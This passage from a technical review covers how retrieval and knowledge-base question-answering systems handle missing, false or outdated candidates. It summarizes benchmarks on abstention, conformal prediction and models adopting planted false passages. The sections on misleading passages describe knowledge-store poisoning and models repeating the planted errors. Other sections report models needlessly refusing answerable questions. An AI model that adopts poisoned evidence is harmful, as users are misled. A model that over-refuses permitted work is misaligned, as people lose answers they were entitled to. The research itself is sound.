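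Models can also favor an option because it is famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that when "none of the above" was the right answer, Qwen2.5-7B chose it only 3.2% of the time and chose a very well-known name 67.5% of the time. If the right answer were missing from a knowledge base, a model like this would tend to choose the most famous entry instead.

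### Missing evidence in retrieved documents

The same problem affects systems that write their answers from retrieved text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if a reader could give a definite, plausible answer from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition does not require the passages to be true.

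Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the passages and found that they were insufficient for 55% of the questions in MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several facts. Models often answered such questions wrongly instead of declining, and retrieval seemed to make this more likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is welcome, because the text allowed the models to answer more questions correctly. But text on the right topic may also make a model more confident than the evidence justifies.

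Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would also lose many right answers, because the leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, needed only one missing link, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answered when they should have abstained and how often they abstained when they could have answered. They wrote 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people so that models could not answer from memory. They also asked the same questions without the relevant documents, and added six with contradictory or cut-off evidence. The table combines the Japanese and English results. The first column is calculated from the paper's reported accuracy.

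| Model | Failed to abstain without adequate evidence | Abstained despite adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most cautious model and GPT-4.1 mini among the least, while Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both unsupported answers and needless refusals. For a system that lacks the evidence for 160 of 1,000 questions, these rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would give about seven fewer unsupported answers than GPT-5 but needlessly decline about 163 more questions. The test is small and the models date from 2025, so the exact size of this trade-off is uncertain, but the results still show why a low rate of unsupported answers is not enough to recommend a model.

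Needless abstention often happened because models couldn't find information they had been given. When Itai and colleagues split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, as can happen in a real retrieval system, nearly all the models failed to find the relevant figures, and they often declined to answer.

### Teaching a system to decline

The simplest remedy is to give the model an explicit option to reject the whole list and tell it that the list may not contain the correct answer. This adds only a sentence to the prompt, but it also makes the model abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly. In a system with a candidate recall of 84%, there are 5.25 questions with the right answer on the list for every question without it. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the option is worthwhile only if it raises abstention on lists without the right answer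 by more than 5.25 points for each percentage point of right answers it loses on the other lists. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, an increase of about half a point is enough.

Asking the model to examine each candidate before choosing also helps. In the video tests by Wang and colleagues, this raised Qwen3-VL's detection of missing answers from 17% to 48%. But its ordinary accuracy dropped by three points, and its average response grew from 8 tokens to more than 1,000.

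Designers can also train a model on questions without a right answer. Tam and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, using its own right and wrong answers as examples. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was right doubled from 28.5% to 57.7%. When the phrase was a wrong option, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, probably because the model now chose it too readily. The training therefore gained 29.2 points on one kind of question and lost 9.4 on the other, and it raises overall accuracy only if the right answer is missing from more than

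9.4 / (29.2 + 9.4) = 24%

of the lists. The training can still be worthwhile below that share, since a needless rejection usually does less harm than a wrong code. Joren and colleagues had less success when they trained models to reply "I don't know" to some questions. The models often gave more right answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

A third approach keeps the model unchanged and rejects its choice if the score is too low. The software has to use the model's original probabilities as scores, before any rescaling. Suppose a model gives the two entries on a list probabilities of 3% and 1%, because most of its probability goes to answers that aren't on the list. If the software rescales these two numbers to add up to 100%, they become 75% and 25%, and the first entry passes a threshold of 70%. A model that answers with a letter has a similar problem,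 since it divides nearly all of its probability among the listed letters.

Even without this mistake, confidence may be a weak signal of whether the right answer is among the candidates. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's confidence fell by only about three percentage points on average when the right answer was missing. The video models were nearly as confident in a wrong option as they had been in the right one.

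Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical model to combine the language model's confidence with a separate judgment of whether the retrieved text was sufficient. The system abstained when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. For Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, this raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by more than 10 points at some thresholds, compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference on MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time. The method needs a second model to judge the text, and it needs questions with known answers to set the threshold. Measuring the open models' confidence also took 20 sampled answers per question, plus repeated checks.

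### Candidate sets with a guaranteed coverage

None of these thresholds comes with a promise about how often the right answer survives. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides one for the candidate set. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers.
2. Give the right answer to each question a score for how badly it seems to fit, so that a lower score means a better fit.
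3. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, α, and find the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate that scores no higher than this.

The new set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. For example, with 99 questions and α at 10%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If a new question is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

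The questions are "of the same kind" if they are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. This assumption fails if doctors start using new abbreviations, the hospital switches to another edition of the vocabulary, or the designer leaves unanswerable questions out of the original 99. Researchers often leave out unanswerable questions when they prepare test sets, as Li and colleagues did for *Decoding on Graphs*.

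The method also cannot keep a candidate that the retriever never found. If candidate recall is 84%, about 16 of the 99 right answers have no score, which leaves 83. Since there is no 90th lowest score, no cutoff on the retrieved list can reach 90% coverage. A target of 80% is possible, but the cutoff is the 80th lowest of the 83 scores, which is so lenient that the lists may be long.

In their survey of systems that combine language models with graphs, Liu and colleagues describe Conformal Path Reasoning, which applies this idea to paths in a knowledge graph. They point out that statistical coverage is separate from whether a path fits the question. Coverage controls how often the candidates include the right answer, and the model still has to choose among them. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so coverage could be 95% for common conditions and 50% for rare ones. The guarantee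 is most useful when a person makes the final choice, and its main drawbacks are the work of collecting the known answers and reading longer lists.

### Searching again or answering from memory

If the right entry is in the store, a wider search may find it, but a longer list of results may add little. In the ICPC-2 test, 200 search results included a suitable code only slightly more often than ten did. When the store has gaps, searching a different source can help more. Liu and colleagues describe Think-on-Graph 2.0, which reads text about the entities in a question before it explores the graph. They also warn that an empty search result doesn't prove a fact false, and may be the correct answer.

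Many systems would start a second search only after the model rejected the first list, which it cannot do under forced choice. If GPT-5-mini behaved as it did on mixed subjects, it would reject about 86 of 160 bad lists and trigger a new search. It would choose a wrong entry from each of the other 74, and the search that might have corrected the error would not run. A system could avoid this by always running the wider search, but every question would then take more time and involve longer lists.

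As a last resort, a system can let the model answer from memory and label the answer accordingly. Think-on-Graph, an earlier system, can do this when it reaches its search limit. This could help a lot with general-knowledge questions, where Pozzi and colleagues' masked models gave no answer to many questions they could have answered from memory.

Having a model generate an answer when retrieval fails is less useful and riskier for medical codes. When Born and colleagues' models wrote SNOMED CT codes for given phrases from memory, fewer than half of the codes were right, and the results would probably be worse for phrases that a retriever had already failed to match. A lookup can remove nonexistent codes, but someone has to check the rest, so the fallback saves work only if correcting a suggested code is quicker than finding one from scratch.

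Liu and colleagues argue that systems should keep facts from a graph distinguishable from a model's own knowledge when they store a conclusion or act on it, so the label has to stay with the answer. If a model produces a code from memory and a hospital saves it in a patient's record without its label, the next system that searches the record will retrieve the code as an established fact.

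## What happens when a candidate is false

A false candidate is harder to detect than a missing answer. If the right answer is missing, a careful model can detect that no candidate fits. But a false candidate concerns the right subject and answers the question, so it will pass a check for whether the model has enough evidence.

For example, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Wikidata still listed the headquarters of the streaming company Roku as Los Gatos, California, although Roku moved to San Jose in 2019. The entry counts as sufficient evidence because it gives a definite, plausible answer to the question of where Roku is based.

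The Roku entry was once true, and readers could at least tell from a date on it that it might be outdated. Wikidata also had entries that were never true, such as one that credited Alberto Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to a bronze foundry. Someone has to compare such an entry with another source to find the mistake, because a date would not reveal it. People can also plant false text in a store to mislead the systems that use it.

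### The same questions with good, missing and false passages

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing and false evidence directly. His benchmark, GRAB-RAG, takes 1,000 questions from two English test sets and gives a model five passages for each, in four versions:

- Supportive: all five passages come from the question's correct sources, with repeats where there are fewer than five.
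- Degraded: three passages come from those sources, and the other two are on a similar topic but lack the answer.
- Missing: all five are on a similar topic but lack the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

Software made each misleading passage by replacing the right answer in a genuine passage with a different answer of the same type. In a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". It could make a clean replacement for 532 of the questions.

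Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When he told them to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, they answered at most 3% of the questions with missing evidence. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The models answered 79% of questions whether the passages were supportive or degraded.

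The table shows the averages for five methods. The last column shows how often a model abstained under each method on questions it had answered correctly with supportive passages under the second method.

| Method | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, supportive passages | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
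| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare the answer with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Reasoning about whether the passage contained enough information to answer the question barely helped, because the misleading passage did contain enough. The models did better on HotpotQA, where a question requires several facts, than on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough. Llama 3.1 8B, told to abstain if it lacked information, answered 28% of the misleading HotpotQA questions and 74% of the others. Setiawan suggests that replacing a name often breaks the connection between two facts, so the models may have noticed an inconsistency in the text without recognizing the falsehood.

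The prompts explain part of the result. They told the models to use only the provided passages, so a model that repeated the planted name was following instructions. The models also had little knowledge of their own to check the passages against, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without them. The experiment therefore shows that telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence does not protect against false evidence, but it does not show how well a more knowledgeable model could spot the error.

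### Checking the store against memory

The fourth method in the table asks the model each question twice, once with the passages and once without. If the model has no confident answer from memory, the system keeps the answer based on the passages. If it has one, the system compares the two and abstains unless they nearly match. When both calls produce an answer, there are four main outcomes:

| Passage | Answer from memory | Result |
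|---|---|---|
| True | The same | Right answer |
| True | Different | Abstains and loses a right answer |
| False | Different | Abstains, as it should |
| False | The same false answer | Wrong answer |

The answers small models give from memory are often wrong, so the second outcome was common. The method withheld half of the correct answers the models would otherwise have given. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the evidence is false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions come with a misleading passage and the other 950 with a supportive one. At the rates in the table, comparing with memory would prevent about 14 answers based on misleading passages and withhold about 436 based on supportive ones, although some of those withheld would have been wrong anyway.

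The fifth method uses an entailment check, in which a separate model decides whether each passage supports the answer from memory, contradicts it or does neither. The system abstains if any passage contradicts the answer. This keeps some correct answers that differ from memory only in wording, but it fails if the model's memory contains the same error as the passage. If the model's answer from memory also names Anne Archer as the singer, the false passage supports that answer and the check finds no contradiction. With this check, Llama answered 15 of the 202 misleading questions from Natural Questions. None of the answers was right, and ten repeated the planted error.

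Shared errors are probably more common in practice than in this experiment, where software chose the false names. A model trained on old web pages may have learned the same former headquarters that an old entry lists. Shared errors could be even more common if a model wrote the store. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a knowledge base of 38 million triples taken from a language model's output. People checked a sample of 200 triples and found 94.5% true and 2% false. If the same model checked this store against what it learned in training, it would tend to accept its own mistakes.

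The entailment check works much better with a reliable reference. As a diagnostic, Setiawan replaced Llama's memory with the known right answer. On Natural Questions, when the passages were supportive, the check then withheld only 1.1% of correct answers, down from 30.5%, and it protected against misleading passages about as well as before. No real system has the right answer in advance, but a second store that different people maintain might be a better reference than the model's memory.

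### How larger models weigh a false passage

Setiawan did not test large models. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions that each had answered correctly without documents. This time, each question came with a document edited to support a particular wrong answer. The study used two prompts. One allowed the model to rely on its own knowledge if the document conflicted with it, and the other told the model to put the document first even if the document seemed mistaken. The table shows how often the systems switched to the planted answer. The trivia figures are averages over three positions of the false claim in the text.

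| Systems | Trivia, own knowledge allowed | Trivia, document first | Medical exam, own knowledge allowed | Medical exam, document first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, such as GPT-5.6 | 9.8% | 21.9% | 11.1% | 24.0% |
| Four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 24.5% | 37.0% | 23.4% | 40.3% |
| Four models trained to use search | 37.6% | 48.0% | 40.1% | 49.9% |

The large models were misled by false documents less often than the small ones, but they lost about a tenth of their correct answers even when they could use their own knowledge. The medical test is the most relevant to choosing answers from a knowledge base because it was multiple choice and the planted false answer was one of the options. These rates can't rank the systems precisely because each system could answer a different set of questions without the documents.

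*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports much higher rates. The experiment placed a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions and gave no instruction about which source to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false answer 98% to 99% of the time. The models' initial ignorance of many of the answers explains little of this result. In another version, the prompt reminded each model of its earlier answer before showing the false sentence, and the three models still switched on 93% to 98% of the questions they had originally answered correctly.

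The three models' behavior depended mostly on the instruction. On 100 of the questions, they always followed the false sentence when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed the false sentence 6% to 12% of the time, close to the rate for large models in Zhou and colleagues' more permissive condition.

The two studies disagree more about prompts that favor the document, likely in part because their evidence took different forms. Zhou and colleagues changed one claim in a longer text, and the rest of the text could still fit the right answer. Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence. He makes a similar point about two older studies, in which models resisted passages with one swapped name far more often than passages written from scratch to support a false answer. A triple or a code description may be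 closer to his single sentence, because it has no surrounding text that could reveal an error.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, tested a setup closer to selection. They gave six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters 959 questions, each with four possible answers and "insufficient information" as a fifth option. The option to which a model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer. When a model had answered a question correctly without evidence, a false passage made it switch to the passage's answer in 75.4% of cases. A true passage about the wrong year, place or person, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question was about 2015, did so in 29.3%.

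The difference suggests that dates make outdated entries less harmful. Adding the year to an old figure turns a false claim about the present into a true claim about the past. The protection is incomplete, because the models recognized only 62.4% of the true but inapplicable passages as inapplicable. The 29.3% average was also raised by one model, OLMo 2 13B, which switched on 72.8% of the questions, while the other five averaged 20.6%.

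Adding a correct passage reduced how often the models chose the false answer from 75.4% to 21.0%. The rate was 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did. Telling the models to abstain if the passages conflicted raised abstention from 1.7% to 44.5%. Wang and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that had it, and a model that compares the passages before answering might do better.

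The result from the small models therefore applies only partly to larger ones. Larger models know more and can use that knowledge to reject false evidence if the prompt allows it. Many designers try to prevent fabrication by telling the model to use only the documents, but this removes most of that advantage. These studies mainly measured how often large models adopted false answers, so they do not show how often these models would abstain in Setiawan's test.

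### How often stores are wrong

Error rates vary greatly with the kind of fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared Wikidata entries about obscure subjects with web sources. All the river mouths passed this check, as did about 95% of founding years, but only 50% of screenwriters and 25% of headquarters did. Each rate comes from a small sample, since there were about 120 checks across all types of fact. Entries about famous subjects may be more reliable.

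Candidates are often false because the knowledge base is updated late. *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that facts reached Wikidata an average of 69 days after they reached Wikipedia, in a sample based on questions to a virtual assistant. Populations, ages, net worths and unmarried partners were among the facts most often out of date. Wikipedia also has errors. A German newspaper checked 1,000 articles in the German edition and found problems in more than a third, according to heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*. An article was counted if it had even one problem, so the error rate per fact must be much lower.

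Software extracts the DBpedia knowledge graph from Wikipedia and introduces errors in the process. *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021) cites an estimate that 12% of DBpedia's triples are wrong. The paper also found that about 27% of entities in the 2016 version had the wrong type, even when it considered only broad categories.

Freebase, the graph behind many of the controlled experiments, has received no updates since 2016. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked the answer keys of 16 knowledge-graph question sets. They judged that only 52% of the sampled answers in WebQSP and 49% in Complex WebQuestions were correct. One key listed Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as Peru's current president. Another listed the year 2005 as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

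These figures make the accuracy scores from those experiments less reliable. A system with a Hit score above 90 on WebQSP has probably matched many answer keys that these auditors would reject. The figures do not measure Freebase's own error rate, since many of the faults came from the people who wrote the keys or from ambiguous questions.

In SNOMED CT, most of the errors that auditors report concern how concepts relate to each other. In the January 2018 release, *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies* found such errors in 14 of 100 sampled concepts about specimens. *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology* found that 25% and 44% of concepts in two samples of eye and vision findings lacked relationships they should have had. A model that chooses codes by their descriptions may never use these relationships, but a system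 that follows them to find broader or related concepts will repeat the errors. Faulty descriptions are more dangerous for selection. Lee and colleagues warn that an ambiguous or incorrect description can lead a clinician to pick the wrong concept, and it could mislead a model in the same way.

### Overruling an entry or correcting it

Under strict selection, a model cannot overrule a false entry, even when the model would have been right. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* initially took points from some models for disagreeing with Wikidata, but an audit corrected several of the Wikidata-based answers and showed that some of those models had been right.

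Letting the model overrule the store also has a cost, because it will sometimes reject true entries. Let e be the share of entries that are false, h the share of false entries for which permission to overrule turns a wrong answer into a right one, and w the share of true entries for which it does the reverse. Permission improves accuracy if

e · h > (1 − e) · w

Zhou and colleagues' medical test allows a rough estimate. For the seven large models, permission to use their own knowledge cut the rate of switching to a false answer from 24.0% to 11.1%. The models knew about 88% of the answers beforehand, so h is about 11%, assuming they gave the right answer whenever permission stopped them from switching. When the documents were correct, permission lowered their accuracy by about two percentage points. Permission therefore improves accuracy only if more than about 14% of entries are false. This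 threshold is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for more than half of the loss, and in the trivia test permission barely lowered the large models' accuracy.

By this estimate, a designer might restrict a model to Wikidata's entries for founding years, about 5% of which are wrong, but not to its entries for headquarters. However, the model's memory of headquarters may also be out of date, so correcting the entries would be safer than relying on that memory.

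Models can also fail to use the corrections that users most need. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 31 points when it had to answer from a document that contradicted its memory. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context is least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or that people dispute. A model writing freely may therefore keep giving an old answer after maintainers update the knowledge base. Enforced selection prevents this as long as the old entry is no longer among the candidates.

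The main advantage of selection here is that, if the system records which entry it used, a person who finds a wrong answer can trace it to that entry and correct it. That one correction fixes every later answer that depends on the entry. SNOMED CT has worked this way for years. According to *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies*, SNOMED CT's scientific director confirmed the errors from one audit, and later releases included his corrections. A fact in a model's parameters has no such entry to edit. Until a false entry is corrected, though, it misleads every user who needs it.

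A traceable source is still weak evidence that an answer is right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial retrieval systems on 3,000 questions each. On ordinary questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Google Gemini's came with retrieved sources. Gemini attached sources to almost every answer, so having a source didn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone has to read the source, and a false entry will still seem to confirm the answer unless the reader knows better or checks elsewhere.

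A correction must also replace the old entry. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a store that contains both "the service runs on port 8000" and the later fact "the service runs on port 8080". The two sentences are so similar that a retriever will return both, and their similarity scores don't show which is current. The order effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the model will often choose the old one if it comes first.

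The proposed remedy is to have a newer entry override an older one if both have the same subject and relation but different values. This works for a port number or a headquarters but not for awards, because a person can win several. It also requires a reliable way to tell when each fact became true, since the most recently added entry may describe an earlier period.

*StaleBench* (2026) warns against overwriting an entry when the history is itself part of the record, as in an audit, and adds that a mistaken merge of two entries cannot be undone. Instead of deleting the old entry, maintainers can mark it as invalid and keep it out of the candidate set. A hospital that also stores the entry and edition behind each code can then find the patients whose records contain the error. Someone still has to review those records, because correcting the knowledge base changes only future answers.
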